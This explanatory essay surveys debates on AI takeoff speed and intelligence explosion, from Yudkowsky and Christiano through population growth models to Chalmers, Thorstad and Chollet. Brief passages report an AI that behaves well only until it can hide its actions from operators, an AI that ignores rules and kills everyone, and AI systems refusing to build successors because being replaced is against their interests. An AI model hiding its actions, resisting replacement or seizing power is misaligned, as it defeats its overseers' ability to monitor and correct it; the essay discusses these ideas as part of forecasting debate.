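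He thought the best argument on the other side was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or running an economy, so their uselessness at both shows little about what a designer could have made of them. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

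### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have had a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have had nearly as much effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, yet it did not produce nearly as much power. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

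He gave another example of how a small gain in ability may suddenly and completely change an AI's behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. It loses that reason once it can hide everything.

Yudkowsky argued that what evolution selected for hardly matters to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Only a modest number of genetic changes separates the two species. Yet the human brain, which evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, later proved general enough to build nuclear plants with the same basic design. Some designs therefore gain a huge range of new abilities from a small addition. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence *must* improve smoothly, but it doesn't show that engineers will find such a design before weaker ones have transformed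 the economy. Yudkowsky also accepted that the methods used to train today's neural networks lead to somewhat more gradual gains than evolution did.

Christiano also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the nuclear comparison. If each neutron sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. The difference in outcome is enormous, but the growth can still be slow. If each improvement in an AI led to 1.001 others and each round took a day, the pace of improvement would take nearly two years to double. A sudden takeoff needs short rounds, or a multiplier that rises well above one very quickly.

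Christiano thought that a system able to go foom in a day would come years after one that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". He attributed jumps like AlphaGo's to a sudden increase in investment. Lone programmers had often set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory arrived with far more money. He argued that when companies have already spent trillions on a technology, they will have found the easy gains. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, or if people long refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

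Yudkowsky's most practical objection was to measuring AI progress by world output. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Zoning rules stop people from building houses, and he argued they would stop AI too. He expected economic growth to stay on trend, at perhaps 5% a year, until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules killed everyone.

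*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result without any catastrophe. Suppose AI runs 0.1% of the economy and that part doubles every three months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World output rises by 4.5% in the first year and 26% in the second, then almost quadruples in the third. Output doesn't double over four years before it doubles within one, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI's growth stayed exponential throughout. The test measures how much notice the economy gets, which can be short even when the technology improves smoothly.

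### What each side expects to see first

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in one field after another, until it contributed as much to AI research as human researchers did. He expected the next doubling of its impact to take about a year rather than weeks, and later doublings perhaps six months and then three. He thought Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, was not yet useful, but he guessed that its income would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and on hardware research at about $100 billion, and he expected the total to reach trillions before any takeoff. He thought Google and its peers might make up 10% to 20% of the American economy by then.

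Yudkowsky said that his model "pretty darn prohibited" investment on this scale, so such investment would count against him. Otherwise he predicted little about the years before takeoff. He could imagine self-driving cars, far better coding programs and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. His confident predictions were about what happens once AI is well above human level. Before that, he expected a powerful prototype that nobody had yet used to transform anything. He thought the company whose AI ended the world might well have true self-driving car technology that was still waiting for approval.

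The two views also differ in how much time people would have to react. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a fast takeoff would give little warning. A slow one would let people test AIs slightly below human level and win government support, though no single group would control the outcome.

Years of rapid, AI-driven growth without a catastrophe would therefore support Christiano. Years of ordinary growth would neither show that Yudkowsky was right, since AI might just be advancing slowly, nor reassure anyone who shared his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky should not claim credit for past surprises if his theory made no different predictions in advance.

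Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. They considered whether Codex's income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but Yudkowsky worried that income would poorly reflect the program's value to its users. Christiano then suggested betting that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win this bet until the world ended.

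## Has any growth trend in history run away or jumped?

World population came close to running away. For about two thousand years it grew faster the larger it became. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of its size between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted a curve to them that goes to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026:

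N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, but the fit could only place the date of infinite population to within five and a half years either way, which is too imprecise to single out a day. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) points out that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

Heinz von Foerster, who worked on cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), and his two co-authors started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they get in one another's way, and then their numbers level off. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hunger and disease, and might grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, which gives the hyperbolic law of the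 previous section with e very close to 1. Each doubling then takes about half of the time that remains.

The curve missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards for fun, which gave a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago but put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

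### Why the population curve broke

The table sets the formula beside the real population. The growth rates are the ones the formula requires at the start of each year.

| Start of year | Formula, billions | Growth rate required | Real population, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | about 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 3.0% | about 5.6 |
| 2024 | 63 | 34% | about 8.2 |
| 2026 | 205 | 114% | about 8.3 |

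The formula was a joke, or half a joke, but it predicted world population very well. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that it beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population only began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still slightly ahead in 1994. The forecast did eventually fail, but it lasted for three decades, longer than the demographer Harold Dorn expected. Two years after the article came out, he wrote that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

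Population growth had started to slow much earlier. According to IBTimes UK, it peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula required only about 1.5% that year and did not reach 2.3% until 1984. The real population therefore moved ahead of the curve in the 1960s, then lost that lead over the next quarter of a century. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1985 would have thought the formula still worked, although growth had been slowing for more than twenty years.

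"He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). In the same article, the demographer Dean Spears explained what the formula left out. Population had shot up mainly because fewer children died, and hardly at all because people had more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Contraception, schooling for girls and the move to cities lowered birth rates further.

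Von Foerster and colleagues recommended cutting the birth rate by about half. The rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though Spears thinks it would probably have fallen without the coercive policies that fear of overpopulation inspired. Population is still rising because death rates have fallen too. *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (Cuthbertson, 2026) cites a United Nations forecast that population will peak near 10.3 billion in 2084.

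Even if families had stayed large, the curve could not have continued to its end. The Week reports that demographers objected at the time that a human population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula requires faster doublings than that from about May 2025.

The day passed quietly. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by IBTimes UK, thought the article was meant as a provocation rather than a literal prophecy. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's archive for evidence of his intent. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, and in an early draft he had humanity "choke" to death in 2026. He changed this to the funnier idea of being squeezed to death. He defended the article in apparent seriousness in the letters pages of *Science* and never wrote about human population again. Cuthbertson, writing on the predicted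 day, discussed the old date alongside today's warnings about AI.

Whatever he intended, the formula did fit the data, which raises the questions of why such a simple formula worked for two millennia and whether anything could restart the process.

### People make ideas, and ideas feed people

Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, offered the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model has two parts. First, more people have more useful ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. If each person stays as inventive as before, doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage by which technology improves each year. Second, for most of history better technology let people feed more children, and the population grew until income per head fell back near subsistence.

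Suppose output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population, the amount of land is fixed, and α is between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A × P^(α−1). If this always returns to the subsistence level s, the population must be

P = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

With α at one half, a 1% rise in technology supports about 2% more people. Technology grows at a rate of gP, where g is a constant and P is the population, so population grows at a rate of gP/(1−α). Because population's growth rate is proportional to population itself, its growth is hyperbolic with e = 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

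Kremer checked this against estimates of world population going back a million years. Growth rates rose roughly in step with population until the twentieth century. But the early figures are informed guesses, so this evidence is weaker than the length of the series suggests.

He also tested the model on regions that had been isolated from one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas divided the inhabited world into five parts: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By about 1500, when Europeans were starting to reconnect them, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. Five regions are a small sample, and they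 differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size, but their ranking matches the model's prediction.

Kremer's model also allows for runaway growth to end. Population can only grow by a few percent a year, so once technology improves faster than that, incomes rise well above subsistence. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Better technology then no longer leads to faster population growth, although a larger population would still produce more ideas.

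Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He argues that technology and population had driven each other upwards for millennia, and that growth stopped accelerating when population dropped out of the feedback loop. AI might restart the acceleration by turning money into researchers, without waiting for people to be born and educated. In the podcast version (SSC Podcast, 2019), Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

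In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, Robin Hanson divided history into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth separated by jumps, whereas Kremer sees one accelerating curve. By Hanson's account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, which was a roughly 60-fold speedup over farming. The early data are too poor to decide between jumps and a smooth hyperbola. Either way, growth has become enormously faster at least twice, and people living under the old rate had little reason to expect it.

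### Nordhaus looks for signs in the accounts

If computers were replacing people in the loop, economic statistics should show it. William Nordhaus, another Nobel-winning economist, worked out which statistics would show it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines an economic singularity as the point after which improvements in computing make growth speed up without limit.

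He argued that it depends on how easily computing can replace everything else. In an economy that spends half its income on computing and half on haircuts, people might insist on having the two in fixed proportion. If the price of computing then halves ten times, its share of spending falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Nearly all the money goes on haircuts, so even free computing would barely make anyone better off. If people instead readily swap haircuts for computing as it gets cheaper, computing comes to dominate the economy, which then grows at computing's pace.

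Nordhaus turned this into seven tests, mostly on American data. On the demand side, he checked whether people were spending a growing share of their money on information goods. On the production side, his tests included whether productivity and wage growth were accelerating, whether owners of capital were taking a rising share of income, and whether computers and software made up a rising share of capital. An approaching singularity should push all of these up.

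By his count, two of the seven were positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. Productivity growth, which matters most, was not accelerating. Even the two positive trends were so slow that he put any crossing about a century away.

These results count against the view that ordinary computerisation was already pushing rich economies towards runaway growth. They are less useful for predicting the effects of AI, because his data end before ChatGPT existed. The tests would also detect a takeoff late, because an AI that had begun to speed up research inside a few laboratories would affect national productivity only after other firms had bought its products and learned to use them. Yudkowsky saw much the same weakness in judging a takeoff by world output.

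### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea that history points to a singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design better ones. He concluded that progress is exponential and that the exponential rate is also rising, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

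He supported the law with two kinds of chart. One shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy from 1900 onwards. The line rises through five technologies (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and gets slightly steeper on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. The other shows milestones from the origin of life through the first stone tools to the personal computer. For each milestone, Kurzweil plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a decade or two.

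*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a thorough Turing test, in which a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil sets the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a single year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also accepted that growth would still be finite in 2045. The curve is very steep by then, but nothing in the formula singles out that year. He chose it by deciding how much machine intelligence would count as a rupture in human history.

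The milestone chart is the weaker of the two. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and this alone can produce the straight line. If someone lists five milestones from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, five from 1,000 to 100 years ago, and five from 100 to 10 years ago, the average gap shrinks from 1,800 years to 180 and then to 18. This apparent acceleration comes entirely from the choice to list five per period. A Roman who used the same method would have found the same acceleration leading up to his own lifetime. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), that the singularity seems to be just ahead whenever you draw such a chart.

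Kurzweil replied that he had taken the milestones from fifteen lists by other people, including Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and that all the lists showed the trend. This answers the suspicion that he cherry-picked the milestones, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, since all fifteen compilers lived in recent times.

Another objection is that growth in the real world follows an S-curve. A new technology or a colony of bacteria grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N is the current size and K is the ceiling. If r is 40% a year, growth is still 36% when N is a tenth of the ceiling, and it drops to 20% only at the halfway point. With noisy data from the lower part of the curve, someone could easily mistake it for an exponential that never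 levels off.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled many of the milestone lists himself, raised this objection against Kurzweil. An S-curve fitted Modis's milestones about as well as an exponential did. On the S-curve, the pace of change peaked around 1990 and should already be slowing.

Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but he said that as one curve flattens, engineers have more and more reason to find a replacement, which starts a new one. Transistors, for example, took over from vacuum tubes once the tubes had shrunk as far as they could. In his account, the exponential is the sum of all these curves. This correctly describes computing in the twentieth century, and critics who announced the end of progress each time a technology matured were wrong. But four successful transitions don't guarantee a fifth, and his law doesn't explain why the next technology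 should arrive by the time it is needed. After passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets, their speed hardly changed for half a century. Supersonic airliners existed, but airlines could not make enough money from them.

Kurzweil's dates, like Vinge's, depend on enough computing power turning into intelligence. If a machine passes a strict Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a good deal of credit for a date he gave decades earlier, but the result would be little evidence for his 2045 date.

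### Ten leaps in 37 trends

A smooth growth curve can hide individual jumps. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines 37 technological trends for such jumps, including the height of the tallest structures, the size of ships, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. The group asked people to suggest cases of abrupt progress, then collected data on those and some others.

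The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if the data were good enough to be sure of it. Ten events met both criteria.

Some of the ten changed the world. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a message in hours, while ships took more than a week. It broke down within a month, and the lasting connection came with another cable in 1866, which is also one of the ten.

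Other jumps had little wider effect. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money for its owners and was eventually used to lay cable. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span in 1931, but its benefits were mostly local to New York.

Several of the jumps look large partly because the earlier trend was so slow. If bridges lengthen by half a percent a year, a doubling equals about 140 years of progress. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons are the most spectacular case when judged by explosive power per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Judged by cost, nuclear weapons fit Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first fairly well, although he had named them as its biggest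 exception.

### From old trends to AI

Dividing ten by 37 does not give a new technology's chance of a large jump (27%), because some trends had more than one jump, and some ran for decades while others ran for thousands of years. The researchers also started from cases that people already suspected of being abrupt, so an ordinary technology should have lower odds. The study supports a rougher conclusion, that jumps worth a century of progress have happened too often for anyone to rule one out for AI, but are rare enough that someone who expects one needs a specific reason.

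None of the technologies in the study could improve itself, either. The ten jumps are therefore evidence about whether a single invention could put one AI system far ahead of the rest, but they are almost no help in predicting what happens when AI systems do the research. Human population is a better precedent for that, because more people produced more ideas, and those ideas in turn supported more people. This is only one case, though, and Hanson's changes of growth rate add at most two more, which is far too few to calculate odds from.

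Human population growth fed on itself for thousands of years, which answers the common argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible because such growth can't last long. The acceleration stopped when growth was only about 2% a year, nowhere near any physical limit, because parents wanted fewer children. AI systems would not have that weakness, since a company with enough chips can copy a program in minutes. They might have another, such as a shortage of electricity or research problems that get harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and we can't learn which from the history of population. The population growth rate began to fall in 1963, but the total did not fall behind the formula until about 1993. If the feedback loop in AI research weakened, the change would probably also show in the rate of improvement well before it showed in the level of capability.

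## Why do most writers name AI as the trigger?

AI differs from most technologies because it produces thinking, which is also what engineers used to make it. An AI system that was good enough at engineering could do the work that created it. Most technologies contribute to their own growth in a more limited way. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which helped supply coal for more steam engines, but people still had to think of better engines. Human population growth was limited in a similar way. For thousands of years, more people led to still more people, but they were not born more intelligent than their grandparents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists AI's ability to take part in developing technology as one of its differences from conventional technology.

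A treatment that made people cleverer could also trigger an intelligence explosion, because it would improve the ability that produced it. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was biological. Writers who name AI as the trigger therefore also have to explain why machines would repeat this cycle of improvement faster than enhanced people would.

### Bostrom compares the routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made the best-known comparison of the possible routes: AI, brain emulation, biological improvement of the brain, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people. He thought superintelligence would most plausibly arrive first through AI, though he was very unsure when.

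Brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. The builders would need less theory than AI researchers do, because they could copy the brain's design without understanding it. But they would need scanners and computers that did not exist when Bostrom wrote, so he ruled out success within about fifteen years. He could not rule out early success in AI, because somebody might in principle write the crucial program on an ordinary computer, although he thought this unlikely to happen soon.

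Genetic selection would let parents choose among embryos. Bostrom estimated that picking the best of ten would add at most about 11.5 points of IQ, and the best of a hundred about 19. The child would then need some twenty years to grow up before helping with research. Laboratories might one day put embryos through several rounds of selection before any child is born, which would add far more, but the children from the final round would still have to grow up. Bostrom thought that biology could probably produce a weak form of superintelligence, and that such people would speed up work on AI.

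He was least impressed by brain-computer interfaces. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second. Making sense of that information is the hard part, and a faster connection would not help.

Machines also have more room to improve. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because the brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once. But engineers can add more chips or swap in faster ones, which nobody can do with the nerve cells in a brain.

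The table compares the routes by the properties that usually come up in this argument.

| Route | Copying | Running speed | Changing the design | Time for one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Minutes, given spare chips | Rises with better hardware | Engineers can edit or retrain it | Minutes to months |
| Brain emulation | Minutes, once the first one works | Rises with better hardware | Possible, but requires understanding the brain | Probably short, once the first one works |
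| Brain-computer interface | Surgery for each person | Nerve cells limit it | Engineers can change only the device | Probably months or years |
| Genetic selection | Each person has to grow up | Nerve cells limit it | Fixed before birth | About twenty years |

These advantages work together. An engineer can try different changes on a thousand copies of a program, keep the version that does best and delete the rest. Treating children that way would be wrong, and the results would take decades. However, a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may all make the same mistake.

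A brain emulation would share most of AI's advantages. But copying a brain more accurately only makes the copy more like the original, so further progress would require redesigning it. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and Bostrom's ranking still looks sensible.

### Chalmers's three premises

Good had argued in 1965 that clever machines would design cleverer ones. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set the argument out in steps, so that a critic would have to say which one fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gives three premises:

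1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, which are deliberately generous limits. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument works even if the machines are not conscious.

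He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a problem with the evolutionary argument. Evolution might almost never produce intelligent life, but anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it did, so we may learn little from its success on ours about how hard the task is. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. To argue that human-level AI is possible, it relied mainly on emulation, which Bostrom thought was a slower route than AI.

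The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* takes its name from this idea. Sex reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because, as Chalmers observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Programming and machine learning seem extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or its training.

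An extendible method is, by definition, one that can be extended to produce something more intelligent. The premise that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI therefore depends on whether the first human-level AI comes from such a method, or at least helps people find one. A critic could deny this by claiming that human intelligence is close to the highest possible level, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers found both claims implausible. Chess and Go programs overtook the best humans and kept improving, so machines don't always stop at our level, though each of those programs plays only a game.

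### Proportionality and defeaters

The argument is most likely to fail at its third premise. This premise requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 rounds, but if the gains start at 10% and halve each round, it never rises more than about 21% in total. The thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

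Faster hardware could shorten each round of design. Suppose designing a new machine takes two years at the first designer's speed, and each new machine is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The rounds then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop the process after a finite number of rounds.

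During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested applying the same reasoning to education. A superteacher would teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, and noted that the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. AI designers have an advantage because they can replace the "brain" itself. Still, the parody shows that Good's reasoning proves very little unless gains in a designer's ability lead to proportional gains in the ability of what it designs.

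Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. Defeaters are things that stop people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. People might also decide against building such systems, or governments might ban them. AI+ systems might refuse to build successors because they realised that being replaced was not in their interests.

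Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the thing most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. But when he discussed a possible government ban on advanced AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. Vinge had expected governments to reason the same way.

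Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if no defeater prevents it, and he counts resource shortages as defeaters. His conclusion would therefore remain true even if a lack of chips stopped AI from improving. The more obstacles he counts as defeaters, the safer his argument becomes, and the less we learn from it about what will actually happen. He admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the resources to use it is blurry.

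### Thorstad asks for evidence of growth

A philosophy journal published 26 responses to Chalmers's article. He was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he suspected his argument might largely depend on. The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the third premise. He asks why anyone should expect intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are many times more intelligent than people.

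He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept Moore's Law going between 1971 and 2014 only by greatly increasing research effort, because each unit of effort became about eighteen times less productive. Machines that took over AI research would also find new discoveries increasingly hard to make.

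Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If a machine can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time but not the rest, making those steps instantaneous only makes the whole process ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and transistors can't shrink much further because they are already only about ten atoms across.

His last reason is that more computing power has improved performance surprisingly little. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements. He points out that if intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

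That comparison is a good argument against treating hardware as a direct measure of intelligence. The evidence from games is weaker because it depends on the scale. Each extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

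Thorstad argues very effectively against Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers's main example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability let him design a computer when an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

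Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff. Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. In one example, a constant effort by people outside the system doubles its intelligence every 18 months, so each further unit of intelligence is easier to add. The system then starts to improve itself, at first contributing as much as the people do, and its contribution grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence now doubles in about seven and a half months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

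Bostrom based the 18-month doubling on Moore's Law and improvements in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's Law was far from constant, and that transistors are not intelligence. Once you correct for both, history suggests that improvement gets harder. The example still shows what follows from Bostrom's assumptions, but it loses its historical support.

None of this shows that an intelligence explosion won't happen, and Thorstad's wording has become more cautious. Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version, which has the same title, calls them "undersupported". AI could also supply enough extra research effort to outweigh falling research productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* cites a reply by Erdil and Besiroglu that growth can still accelerate if the returns to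 new ideas diminish slowly enough. Quantitative models are needed to judge whether they do.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not require endless gains in intelligence. Hundreds of AI+ systems, each thinking far faster than a person, could in his view come close to superintelligence together, even if none of them designed anything much cleverer. Thorstad disputes the prediction of a rise of several orders of magnitude, but a smaller rise could still be an intelligence explosion in the wider sense and change the world beyond recognition.

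### Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility", and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the essay under the new title. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes a summary in which Chollet says that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He argues that our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He adds that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself, a claim Mind Matters (2018) also quotes.

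Chollet disputes the second and third premises, and also the assumption behind them that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning. In his view, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being human. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see anyone use this "trivial" theorem to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. Most of the problems it covers have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky explained the point with coins in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses a rule that Laplace made famous, and after M heads and N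 tails gives heads a chance of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67%. The first forecaster does well with one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule eventually does well with any coin that has a fixed bias. If a sequence alternates between heads and tails, a person can do better still by noticing the pattern. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and human intelligence, which has taken people to the Moon, is more general than an octopus's.

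Chollet's point that a brain achieves little without a culture is harder to dismiss, because children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. Chalmers replied to similar critics that if a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can give AI both. To some extent they already have, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. After playing against itself for three days, it was far better than any human, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many centuries. But AI can't learn medicine or politics that way, because unlike Go they don't have fixed rules and a clear winner, and can't be played out millions of times inside a computer.

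Chalmers also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence, so it doesn't require comparing how intelligent different kinds of minds are. It requires only a particular ability, such as programming, that helps to produce systems with more of the same ability. If that ability also helps with other abilities that people care about, such as skill in science, those will improve too.

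Chollet also argues from diminishing returns. He thinks science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving system, because scientists build tools that help later scientists. Yet he sees only linear progress in science, despite rapid growth in the number of researchers, and he expects AI to run into similar obstacles. This argument directly challenges proportionality, and Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips make it more convincing. But there is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so it is difficult to say whether progress is linear. The claim that no self-improving system can grow exponentially in practice is also too strong, because world population has done so in the past.

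### Thinking and experiment

Max More told Vinge in 1998 that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments. Ten years later, Kevin Kelly named the opposite belief "thinkism" in an essay of that title. He argued that nobody could cure ageing by thinking alone, because people don't have enough data and collecting more takes time. Cells and patients in medical trials change at their own pace.

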